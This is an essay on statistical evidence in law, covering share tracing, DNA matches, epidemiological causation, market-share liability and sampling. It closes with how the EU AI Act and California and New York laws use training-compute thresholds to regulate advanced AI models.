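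The investors' expert treated every share as an independent random draw. On that assumption, the probability that at least one of Burke's first 3,000 shares came from the offering was

1 − (1 − .9985)³⁰⁰⁰,

which is practically 1. Even for a single share it was .9985, higher than the .96 in Nesson's prison yard. Higginbotham (2005), in *Krim v. pcOrder.com, Inc*, held for the Fifth Circuit that neither Burke nor Petrick could sue.

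He relied mainly on the statute, in which Congress gave the right to sue to some shareholders and not others. The expert's method would give it to nearly everyone. If only 2 per cent of the shares on the market came from an offering, a buyer of 35 shares would have a 51 per cent chance of owning at least one of them. Congress can protect people who are merely at risk when it wants to, as it did in the Clean Water Act, which lets people sue if they have an interest that "may be adversely affected". Higginbotham thought that if the practice of pooling shares had made section 11 useless to many later buyers, Congress should fix that.

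A buyer who probably owns one share from the offering would have a claim for the loss on only one share, so the worry about the 35 shares is less serious than it looks. But the statutory argument doesn't depend on the size of the award. It would not apply to an ordinary accident claim, though, because no statute divides accident victims into those who may sue and those who may not.

Higginbotham also gave reasons that would apply much more widely. A random American has a 99.83 per cent chance of living outside Wyoming, he wrote, but could not use that figure alone to satisfy the rule that lets people from different states sue each other in federal court. He compared this with Blue Bus. The expert had shown what anyone with 3,000 shares would probably own, and Higginbotham thought this revealed nothing about what Burke actually owned. He accepted that the ordinary civil standard applied, and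 said he was not casting doubt on statistical evidence in general.

This general reasoning is harder to accept. On the expert's assumptions, about four or five of Burke's 3,000 shares would have come from insiders, and almost certainly fewer than fifteen. Nobody could say which ones, but that would hardly matter, because the shares were interchangeable and he had bought them at about the same time. A court could have reduced his damages by a fraction of one per cent.

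In a footnote, Higginbotham imagined a market with 900 shares from an offering and 100 others. A buyer with 101 shares would have to own at least one from the offering, and he suggested, without deciding, that she could therefore sue. A buyer with 100 shares apparently could not, although the chance that 100 randomly selected shares would include none from the offering is less than one in 10¹³⁹. Both buyers would rely only on the total counts, and neither could trace a single share. The 101st share matters because it rules out the possibility that she owns none from the offering, so the distinction seems to require certainty, which the preponderance standard does not.

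A change in stock exchange rules in 2018 brought the problem back. In a traditional public offering, existing shareholders usually have to wait before selling, so for a time every share on the market comes from the offering. In a direct listing, the company issues no new shares, and existing holders can sell at once. The messaging company Slack went public this way on 20 June 2019, with 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones available. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 30,000 that day and sued when the price fell. In 2023 the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 11 requires tracing even in a direct listing, and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

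There Pirani argued that the chance that none of his 30,000 shares was registered was "infinitesimally small". Miller (2025), in *Pirani v. Slack Technologies, Inc*, ordered the dismissal of his claims, mainly because he had insisted for years that tracing was impossible and could not now change his position. Miller also rejected the probability argument on legal and factual grounds. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision required investors who bought on the exchange to trace the chain of title for their shares. Pirani had also assumed 30,000 independent draws, when he might have bought all his shares from one seller who held only unregistered ones.

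That factual point weakens Pirani's case more than it would have weakened Burke's. If all of Burke's shares had come from one random seller whose holding was entirely of one kind, the probability that they were from the offering would still have been .9985. For Pirani it would have been 118/283, or about .42, which is below the civil standard. With two independent sellers, the probability that at least one sold him registered shares rises to .66, and with five to .93. He therefore needed far fewer than 30,000 draws, but he did need some evidence about his trades, and he had alleged nothing to support the assumption. He also needed to know that holders of registered and unregistered shares were equally keen to sell, because the 42 per cent is the proportion of registered shares among those available, which may differ from the proportion among those traded.

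Courts disagree about how much an investor must allege at the start of a case. Martinotti (2024), in *In re Coinbase Global, Inc. Securities Litigation*, let claims over the cryptocurrency company's direct listing go ahead. According to A&O Shearman's *Cryptocurrency Platform Seeks Interlocutory Review*, the investors had no facts that traced any particular share, but the court was willing to infer tracing from the proportion of registered shares at the time they bought. Bloomberg Government's *Slack Supreme Court Ruling Spurs Divergent Paths on Standing* contrasts this with a stricter ruling about Palantir. It also reports Coinbase's objection that the court had relied on a possibility that the plaintiff bought registered shares, not on an allegation that he did. Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Trims Investor Suit, Loses Listing Appeal Bid* (2025) reports that Coinbase failed to get an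 immediate appeal on the point in autumn 2025.

In August 2026 the same judge denied Coinbase's third motion to dismiss, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, KTMC, in *NJ Federal Court Rejects Coinbase’s Renewed Dismissal Bid in Securities Litigation* (2026). The proportion of registered shares has helped the lawsuit survive dismissal, which requires only a plausible claim. Nobody has yet had to decide whether it would prove the claim at trial.

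Most of the other recent decisions are strict. Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Section 11 Claim on Traceability Grounds* (2026) describes a California court's 2025 dismissal of a claim against the shoe company Allbirds. Certain employees had been free to sell unregistered shares during the first week of trading. In March 2026 the Second Circuit rejected investors' claim in *Knapp v. Barclays PLC*. The investors had received their notes in exchange for old ones, but the document they challenged covered only notes that the bank still held. On the court's reading, none of their notes came from the challenged offering, so probability was not at issue.

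### What a DNA match proves

A DNA profile records how many times certain short sequences repeat at chosen places in a person's DNA. In a database search, a laboratory compares the profile from a crime scene with the stored profiles of many people, most of whom are not suspects. If one matches, an expert usually reports the random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same profile.

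Jurors can easily commit the prosecutor's fallacy with this number. Veysey's lawyer made the same mistake about the fires when he treated the probability of four fires by chance, one in 1.773 trillion, as the probability that his client was innocent. Posner's opinion repeats the lawyer's claim without correcting it.

Suppose a man left a stain at a crime scene, and 20 million men could have done so, each equally likely before the test. A database search finds one match, and the random match probability is 1 in 10 million. We would expect about two of the other men to match by coincidence, so if nothing else distinguishes the matched man from them, the probability that he is the source is 1/(1 + 2), or about one third. The search will also have ruled out everyone else in the database, which raises this slightly. Someone who commits the fallacy would put the probability at 99.99999 per cent.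 The table shows how the correct probability changes with rarer profiles.

| Random match probability | Coincidental matches expected among the other men | Probability that the matching man is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2 | 33% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 quintillion (10¹⁸) | 0.00000000002 | Almost 100% |

The English Court of Appeal reasoned in a similar way in *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996). It explained that if one person in a million has the DNA profile, perhaps 26 men in the United Kingdom share it. If a court knows only that the defendant has the profile and was in the country, the probability that he is the criminal is 1 in 26. Evidence that would be weak alone, such as the fact that he lived nearby, can then make a large difference.

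With much rarer profiles, courts have allowed convictions based on DNA alone. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), the random match probability was one in a quintillion, and the Missouri Court of Appeals held the evidence sufficient. The court also required the location, quantity and type of the DNA to be inconsistent with casual contact.

In *R v FNC* (2015), the English Court of Appeal held that a jury could consider a case based on DNA that the offender had left directly while committing the crime. *R v Tsekiri* (2017) was harder because the DNA was on the door handle of a car whose driver had been robbed, and people touch door handles for many reasons. The court still upheld the conviction and rejected any rule that DNA on an object at the scene can never be enough by itself. It told judges to consider, among other things, whether the object was movable, whether it had a clear link with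 the offence, and whether the defendant had offered an innocent explanation.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that a criminal court must reject every purely statistical case. In *Krim*, Higginbotham tried to distinguish DNA from the share figures on two grounds. The first, that DNA seldom stands alone, does not apply to *Abdelmalik*. The second was that a DNA test can clear a suspect, since a failure to match shows that he was not the source. The composition of a pool of shares could not have shown that Burke's shares came from somewhere else.

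That second point is close to Enoch and Fisher's explanation that DNA evidence is sensitive. If the defendant had not left the stain, the laboratory would most probably not have found a match. Sensitivity accounts for the difference between a DNA match and a fleet share, and does so better than normic support, which a DNA match lacks. But sensitivity doesn't settle whether a match is strong enough. The match in the first row of the table is also sensitive, yet it leaves the man's involvement less probable than not. Sensitivity also doesn't show that the source of the DNA is the criminal. If Tsekiri had touched the door handle innocently, the match would have been the same.

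The legal scholar Andrea Roth argues in *Safety in Numbers?* (2010) that an extremely high probability that the defendant is the source of the DNA can produce the actual belief and moral certainty that proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires. She suggests that when a database match is the only evidence, courts should require a source probability of at least 99.9 per cent. In the example with 20 million men, a random match probability of 1 in a billion would fail that test, and passing would require about 1 in 20 billion.

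Unlike sensitivity, Roth's proposal gives courts a usable minimum, and it explains why they might accept a quintillion to one while rejecting weaker matches. It is less clear why the size of the probability should matter so much for DNA and so little elsewhere. The chance that any given share of Burke's came from the offering was above 99.8 per cent, and if 9,999 of 10,000 prisoners had joined in a killing, many people would still hesitate to convict one picked at random. So the courts' acceptance of DNA probably depends on both a very small chance of coincidence and a test that would most likely have cleared the wrong man. Once coincidence is as unlikely as one in a quintillion, the remaining doubts are mostly about close relatives, how the DNA got there and the laboratory errors that worry Steele and Colyvan.

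## Court decisions on populations, causes and samples

In the cases about buses, shares and DNA, the court had to work out whose bus, share or blood it was. In lawsuits over drugs and industrial dust, it has to work out what caused an illness. Both sides may agree that the plaintiff took the defendant's drug and later fell ill, but not know whether the drug was the cause. Examining the patient often doesn't help, which leaves a comparison between groups of people as the only evidence.

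### Relative risk and the probability of causation

In *Causality and Association*, Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie (2007) distinguish between whether a substance causes a disease in a population, which lawyers call general causation, and whether it caused one plaintiff's disease, which they call specific causation. General causation is a fact about a population, so group statistics are the natural evidence for it. Lennings (2020) writes in *Statistics in Adjudicative Fact-Finding* that the step from the group to the individual has dominated the debate about statistical evidence.

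Courts often take that step using the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of a disease among people exposed to a substance divided by the rate among similar people without the exposure. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people get a disease and the relative risk is 3, so that 30 in every 10,000 exposed people get it. Ten of those thirty would have fallen ill anyway, and the exposure accounts for the other twenty. If nothing distinguishes one of the thirty patients from the rest, the probability that the exposure caused his illness is 20/30, or .67. In general, if the rate without the exposure is *r*, the probability of causation is

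(RR × *r* − *r*) / (RR × *r*) = (RR − 1) / RR.

A relative risk of 1.5 gives a probability of causation of .33, and a relative risk of 2 gives exactly .5. A plaintiff who must show that causation is more likely than not therefore needs a relative risk above 2. Lawyers refer to this threshold as "doubling the risk".

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a draft summary of American law on injuries, sets out what the calculation assumes. The study must have found a real causal effect, rather than a result of chance, bias or some other difference between the groups, and must have measured the size of that effect reasonably well. The plaintiff must also resemble the people in the study in dose, age, health and exposure to other causes, and this requirement raises the reference class problem again.

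The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object to the formula even when the study is perfect. It counts only the extra cases, but a substance can also harm people who would have got the disease anyway, by bringing it on sooner. Suppose that by age 70, 10 in every 1,000 unexposed people and 15 in every 1,000 exposed people have developed a certain cancer. The formula gives 5/15, or .33. But if the exposure also brought on the other ten cancers a decade early, it harmed all fifteen patients, and the numbers at age 70 would be the same. The formula therefore gives only a minimum probability that the exposure harmed the plaintiff, and a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably did no harm. This objection is serious in cancer cases but matters much less for birth defects, because an exposure can't bring them on years sooner.

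### Bendectin and the doubling rule

Many American decisions on this point come from lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Families blamed it for their children's limb defects, which occur in about one in a thousand births without the drug. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Ninth Circuit held that the plaintiffs had to show a rate above two in a thousand among children whose mothers took Bendectin (Kozinski, 1995). None of their epidemiologists said the rate was that high. The court excluded the experts' evidence, and the families lost without a trial.

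Kozinski admitted in a footnote that any such rule will be unfair to somebody. If a million pregnant women take a drug with a relative risk of 1.9 and 1,900 of their children are affected, the drug will have injured 900 of those children, but none can recover. If the relative risk is 2.1, the drug will have injured 1,100 of 2,100 affected children, and all 2,100 can recover.

He also wrote that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". That goes too far, because a relative risk of 1.9 gives a probability of .47, which is too low for a verdict by itself but needs only a little other evidence to support one. In another footnote, he described how a plaintiff might add such evidence, by showing that she never had some other known risk factor. As an invented example, suppose the rate of a defect is 4 per thousand births among women who drink, whether or not they smoke.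 Among women who don't drink, the rate is 2.5 per thousand for smokers and 1 for non-smokers. If half of the women in each group drink, the overall rates are 3.25 for smokers and 2.5 for non-smokers, a relative risk of only 1.3. If a smoker shows that she never drinks, the relative risk that applies to her is 2.5, and the probability that smoking caused her child's defect rises from .23 to .6.

In Texas, Owen (1997) also tied the civil standard to a doubled risk and ruled against a family in a Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner*. Owen denied that a relative risk above 2 was a "litmus test", because a badly designed study can produce one. Owen conceded that science "cannot tell us what caused a particular plaintiff's injury" and called the rule for accepting statistical evidence a policy decision.

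Texas courts have applied the rule strictly. Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old with a long history of heart disease, died of a heart attack less than a month after starting the painkiller Vioxx. Hecht (2011), in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al*, held that his family's evidence did not meet the *Havner* requirements. According to vLex's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use Of Epidemiological Evidence* (2011), plaintiffs now need two independent studies that show a doubled risk in circumstances much like their own.

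These requirements are strict, but a plaintiff who meets them can get to a jury on evidence much like that in Blue Bus. The American Law Institute reports that courts generally let a jury find specific causation when a sound group study shows that exposure more than doubles the risk. Such a finding isn't sensitive, because the studies would have shown the same relative risk even if Bendectin had not caused this child's defect.

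Statistical evidence may be easier to accept in drug cases for two reasons. Posner's suspicions about a plaintiff who offers only statistics carry little weight when nobody could have found better evidence. The incentives are also better than in the rodeo case, because a company that makes its drug safer lowers the relative risk that plaintiffs can later use against it.

### Mrs Costello's asbestos

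Asbestos causes nearly every case of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court set aside a jury's verdict for a mesothelioma victim's family because the family had not shown an exposure that doubled the risk. A dissenting judge objected that even low exposures can cause the disease. A concurring judge replied that, if so, studies will show a doubled risk at a lower dose, and the burden of proof can stay the same.

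English law took a very different approach, as the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) shows. Enid Costello worked at Greif's factory in Ellesmere Port from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. Greif had wrongly let asbestos dust spread through the building, but her exposure was light, and she also breathed the small amount of asbestos that is in the air everywhere. The trial judge found that her work had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 in a million, or by about 18 per cent. Under the formula, the probability that Greif's dust caused her illness is 4.39/28.39, or about .15. The judge dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court held Greif liable for the whole loss.

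Nobody on the court thought that a probability of .15 met the standard of the balance of probabilities. Since *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* in 2002, a claimant with mesothelioma has only had to prove that the defendant wrongfully and materially increased the risk of the disease. The House of Lords decided in 2006 that each such defendant should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, but Parliament quickly made each one liable in full. Lady Hale accepted that this makes defendants pay for illnesses they probably didn't cause.

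The judges also discussed whether statistics could prove causation where this special rule doesn't apply. Their remarks don't bind later courts, but they address the puzzle unusually directly. Lord Rodger used an example from an earlier judge, Lord Mackay. Of 100 men who work with brick dust, 30 get dermatitis if they shower afterwards and 70 if they don't. Of those 70, 30 would have got it anyway, so the probability that the lack of a shower caused dermatitis in a man who couldn't shower is 40/70, or .57. Lord Rodger thought this proves only that the missing shower was *probably* the cause, whereas a court has to find, on the balance of probabilities, that it actually was. Unless a special rule applied, he wanted some non-statistical evidence as well.

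The problem with this distinction is that all evidence leaves a fact only probable, and courts applying the civil standard then treat it as proved. Lord Phillips quoted a Scottish judge who made a similar point. Lord Rodger's own example of sufficient further evidence is that the claimant fell ill immediately after taking a drug. The timing helps only because illness so soon after a dose is more common when the drug is responsible than when it isn't. A better reason for requiring such evidence is sensitivity, since the claimant would probably have fallen ill at some other time if the drug had not been the cause.

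Lord Dyson saw no reason in principle why strong enough statistics should not suffice. He borrowed a distinction from the legal writer Steve Gold between "fact probability", such as the three-in-four chance that a cab was blue, and "belief probability", the judge's own confidence that it was blue. A very high fact probability may justify the belief. This view is close to Roth's view of DNA matches, and it doesn't help a claimant whose probability is only .57.

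Lord Mance hoped that statistics alone would prove a case only in "the rarest of cases", because the law should not treat people "and even companies" as statistics. Lady Hale wrote that the presence of twice as many blue taxis as yellow ones on the road does not prove that a blue one ran her over. But she also noted that judges already rely on hunches about what people usually do, and she asked why the hunches of middle-aged and mostly middle-class men should count for more than careful research.

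Lord Phillips accepted the logic of the doubling rule, but he objected that a relative risk barely above 2 is a tenuous basis for a finding and that the data on mesothelioma were poor. He also misstated the rule for separate, competing causes, writing that one of them should be more than twice as likely as all the others together, which would require a probability above two thirds. On the balance of probabilities, it only has to be more likely than the others together. Greif's dust would have met that test if it had more than doubled Mrs Costello's total risk by adding more than 24 in a million.

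### Paying for a share of the market

In cases about the drug DES, the cause of the injury was clearer than the identity of the manufacturer. Doctors in the United States prescribed DES for decades to prevent miscarriage, and some daughters of women who took it later developed a vaginal cancer that is otherwise extremely rare in young women. About 200 companies had made the drug, often to the same formula, and by the time the daughters fell ill, few could find out which company had made their mothers' pills.

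An older rule covered plaintiffs who can't say which of several wrongdoers injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. The American Law Institute's modern version of the rule requires the plaintiff to sue everyone who exposed her to the risk. Judith Sindell had sued only a few of the 200 companies, so perhaps none of those she sued had made the pills.

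In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court adopted a new rule that made each company pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. The rule applied if the companies in court had together sold a substantial share of the DES. Krauss includes cases with unidentifiable wrongdoers among those in which courts already let statistics suffice. Statistics do suffice for liability under this rule, but they don't prove who made the pills. A company with a tenth of the market pays a tenth of the damages even though it probably didn't make the pills.

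In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), New York's highest court held companies that had sold DES for use in pregnancy liable in proportion to their shares of the national market. A company had to pay its share even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother never took its pills. That proof would have cleared the company if the court had treated market share as evidence of who made the pills. The court instead based liability on the total risk each company had created.

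Market-share liability is a more honest way to compensate the daughters than finding that the largest seller made every pill. It also depends on facts missing in Blue Bus. The DES companies had all sold the same drug to the same kind of patient, so each had done what the plaintiff complained of. In Blue Bus, only one driver had forced Betty Smith off the road.

### From a pattern to one decision

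Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and his colleagues. After allowing for 39 other factors, Baldus's team found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants charged with killing a white person as for those charged with killing a Black person.

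In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), Justice Powell assumed for the sake of argument that the study was valid, but McCleskey still lost by five votes to four. To win on equal protection grounds, he had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Powell acknowledged that courts infer such a purpose from statistics in disputes about hiring and jury selection. But he reasoned that fewer people make those decisions and they can be asked to explain them, whereas each capital jury is new and doesn't give reasons. He also required exceptionally clear proof, because criminal justice depends on discretion.

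Justice Brennan in effect calculated the probability of causation in his dissent. Among cases about as serious as McCleskey's, juries imposed death in 34 per cent of those with white victims and 14 per cent of those with Black victims. So 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing white victims would not have received that sentence if their victims had been Black. The relative risk is 2.4, which gives a probability of causation of .59. A drug study with the same result would satisfy the doubling rule for a plaintiff. But the figure doesn't show whether a prosecutor or a juror meant to discriminate against McCleskey, and Powell required proof of that.

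McCleskey arguably lost his equal protection claim because he had proved a rate and needed to prove an event. But he also argued that the risk of racial bias in Georgia's sentencing made his punishment cruel and unusual, and a study of Georgia's sentencing was the right evidence for that claim. Powell rejected this argument too, for reasons that had little to do with the limits of statistics. They included his fear that accepting the argument would put the whole criminal justice system in doubt and his view that legislatures were better placed to deal with the problem.

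In some employment cases, the court does have to decide about a pattern, because the US government can sue an employer for a regular practice of discrimination. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that gross statistical disparities alone can, in a proper case, be enough for an initial showing of such a practice, and the employer must then rebut that showing. The government doesn't have to identify which applicants would have got a job.

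*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) failed partly because the plaintiffs had to connect an overall pattern to individual women. They sought to sue for about 1.5 million women over pay and promotions, which Wal-Mart mostly left to local managers. The Supreme Court found no common question that linked so many separate decisions. It also rejected a plan to try a sample of the claims, then multiply the proportion found valid by the number of remaining women and the average award. Justice Scalia called this "Trial by Formula". Wal-Mart was entitled to show that it had a lawful reason for each woman's pay or promotion, and a finding about a manager in one store is very little evidence about a manager in another.

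Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, the court let more than 3,000 workers at an Iowa pork plant rely on a sample. Tyson had not recorded how long they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, so an expert used 744 videotaped observations to estimate an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and just over 21 in a third. A jury awarded the workers about $2.9 million. Justice Kennedy asked whether each worker could have used the same sample in an individual lawsuit. Each could, because they all worked in one plant under one policy, and an earlier decision allowed reasonable estimates where an employer had failed to keep proper records. By contrast, a woman suing Wal-Mart alone could not have relied on how a manager treated someone in another store.

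Similarity is a matter of degree, though, and Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the workers' times varied widely. This matters because overtime is due only after 40 hours a week. Suppose a man's other work came to 39 hours and 20 minutes over five days. Adding the average of 18 minutes a day brings his week to 40 hours and 50 minutes, so Tyson owes him overtime. If he actually needed only 6 minutes a day, he worked 39 hours and 50 minutes, and Tyson owes him none. An average that is accurate for the plant can therefore give the wrong result for an individual worker. Kennedy's decision is easiest to defend as a rule about who should bear the risk of such errors, since Tyson could have kept the records.

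### Judging a consignment from a sample

Inspection law often avoids the need to infer anything about an individual item from evidence about the group. In *United States v. 43½ Gross Rubber Prophylactics* (1946), the government sued a shipment of 6,264 condoms, since American food and drug law lets it proceed against the goods themselves. It had tested only a sample and found defects in some of the condoms, and a federal court in Minnesota condemned the shipment. Testing a condom for leaks makes it unsaleable, so a rule that required proof about each one would have been useless.

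An inspector who works this way first has to decide what share of defective items is tolerable and how many defects in a sample will lead to rejection. Suppose she draws 100 items at random from a large consignment and rejects it if she finds more than three defects. She will reject about 2 per cent of consignments in which one item in a hundred is defective, and about 93 per cent of those in which seven in a hundred are. A larger sample would let her reject fewer good consignments and accept fewer bad ones. She must draw the items at random from the whole consignment, because those in the top box may not be typical of the rest.

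Even when the sampling is sound, inspectors must judge a consignment by the right legal standard. California inspectors used to weigh samples of packaged bacon and order a whole lot off sale if its average weight fell short of the label. In *Jones v. Rath Packing Co* (1977), the US Supreme Court stopped them from applying that rule, but only because federal law allowed for moisture the bacon lost after packing and California's rule did not, not because of any fault in the sampling.

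These samples differ from the fleet share in two ways. First, they come from the consignment on trial, so a better consignment would probably have produced better results, which makes a finding based on them sensitive. Second, the court has to decide only the consignment's overall quality, which is a rate that a random sample can measure. Whether statistics can suffice therefore depends a good deal on how lawmakers define the wrong. In *Fairchild* and *Sindell*, judges who could not discover what had happened to one person held defendants liable for the risk they had created.

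The same sample can be strong evidence about a rate but weak evidence about a particular event. Suppose the inspector finds seven leaking condoms in her sample of 100. If the true rate were one in a hundred, she would find at least seven in only about one of every 14,000 such samples, so she has excellent grounds to condemn the shipment. But if a customer bought one of the untested condoms, threw it away and later sued because it had leaked, the sample alone would put the probability that it had leaked at about .07.

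## How laws and company rules define a dangerous-capability line for AI models

Lawmakers who want to control dangerous AI models also have to decide what someone must prove. They could attach duties to a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A regulator would then have to find that a particular model had reached that threshold. The laws of the European Union, California and New York mostly don't require this finding. The EU presumes that a model has advanced capabilities based on the amount of computation used to train it, and the two states mainly regulate what developers publish, report and promise. AI companies define dangerous abilities in their own rules, but they sometimes apply the matching safeguards without deciding whether a model has the ability.

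### From training compute to a legal finding

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating these models according to their capabilities. The strictest duties apply to providers of models "with systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control.

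A model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the text in force since July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The line therefore moves whenever the best models improve, and the definition doesn't include any particular dangerous ability.

Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words in the training text). By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line.

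The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in the details. The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The presumption works as follows:

1. Before the main training run, the provider estimates how much computation the model will need. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.
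2. Once the model passes the line, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Nobody has to test it first.
3. With the notification, the provider may argue that this model is an exception. The provider has to supply the evidence.
4. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.
5. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

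This procedure bases a legal finding about one model on its membership of a class. The reference class is models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the base rate is the share of them that match the most advanced models. In the notification, the provider only has to give the amount of computation and explain how it arrived at the figure. It may have to send the notification before the model exists.

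Training compute is still better evidence than a bus company's share of the traffic. It is a fact about this particular model and helps to cause its abilities, which is the kind of connection Thomson thought the traffic share lacked. But a finding based on compute isn't sensitive, because if the provider had used poor data and produced a weak model, the training would have taken just as much computation and the Act would presume the same capabilities.

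The provider can use other evidence to rebut the presumption. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, data and training methods. Forecasts usually rely on how other models' performance has grown with their size, so before training, both the presumption and the rebuttal may be based on statistics about similar models. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so a provider has a better chance of rebutting the presumption if its model is barely over that threshold.

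A provider can also admit that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission won't accept safeguards as support for this argument. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons may help a company fulfil its duty to reduce risk, but it doesn't exempt the company from that duty.

In another part of the guidelines, the Commission treats 10²³ training operations only as a sign that a model which can generate language is general-purpose. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose. Exceeding 10²⁵ operations, by contrast, has legal effect until the provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

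### A fixed number and a moving line

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the Act's thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities. A fixed number may not stay a strong predictor for long. Suppose ten models exceed 10²⁵ operations and eight of them match the best models' capabilities. The base rate is .8, as in Blue Bus. If sixty models exceed the number a few years later and only twelve match the best, the base rate is .2, and the presumption is false for most of the models it covers.

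In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended other parts of the Act in 2026, left the threshold at 10²⁵.

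A presumption that is usually false can still be good policy. Under Kaplan's formula for weighing mistakes, a base rate of .2 justifies the extra duties if missing a dangerous model is more than four times as bad as imposing the duties on an ordinary one. That seems plausible, since the provider only has to do some testing, reporting and security work, and nobody accuses it of wrongdoing. The burden also falls on the side with better access to the facts, as it does under Holbrook's presumption about the Hertz truck.

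### When the Commission has to make its own case

A model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations is not presumed to have systemic risk, but the European Commission can still designate it as having such risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission must conclude that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It says the criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users and access to tools. A designation could therefore rest partly on how many people use a model, so it would not necessarily show that the model can do anything dangerous. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

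The Commission can also test a model itself. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), it may do this if the provider's documents don't settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets it demand the same access that the provider's employees have, including access to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers did. The Commission would then have own-trial results, meaning aggregate results from repeated tests of the model in question, without having to rely on the provider's tests.

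Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer them. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

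Suppose a provider trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, notifies the Commission and then never evaluates the model. To fine the provider for this, the Commission would have to prove how much computation it used, that it did not evaluate the model, and that it acted intentionally or negligently. If the provider had not rebutted the presumption, the Commission would not need to prove that the model was dangerous.

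In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market after a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks justified at first sight. So a company could temporarily lose the right to sell a model on less evidence than the Commission would need to fine it.

### What California and New York require somebody to prove

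The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The main duties fall on large developers, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

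These laws make 10²⁶ operations part of the definition of a frontier model, so courts don't have to infer anything from the number. Because the definition doesn't refer to ability, a developer can't avoid the law by showing that its model is weak, and being covered doesn't imply that the model is dangerous. Lawmakers presumably chose the number because they expected large models to be more capable, but regulators don't have to repeat that inference for each model.

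A large developer in California must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds. It must also report certain safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer doesn't publish required information, doesn't report an incident, makes a materially false statement or doesn't follow its own framework.

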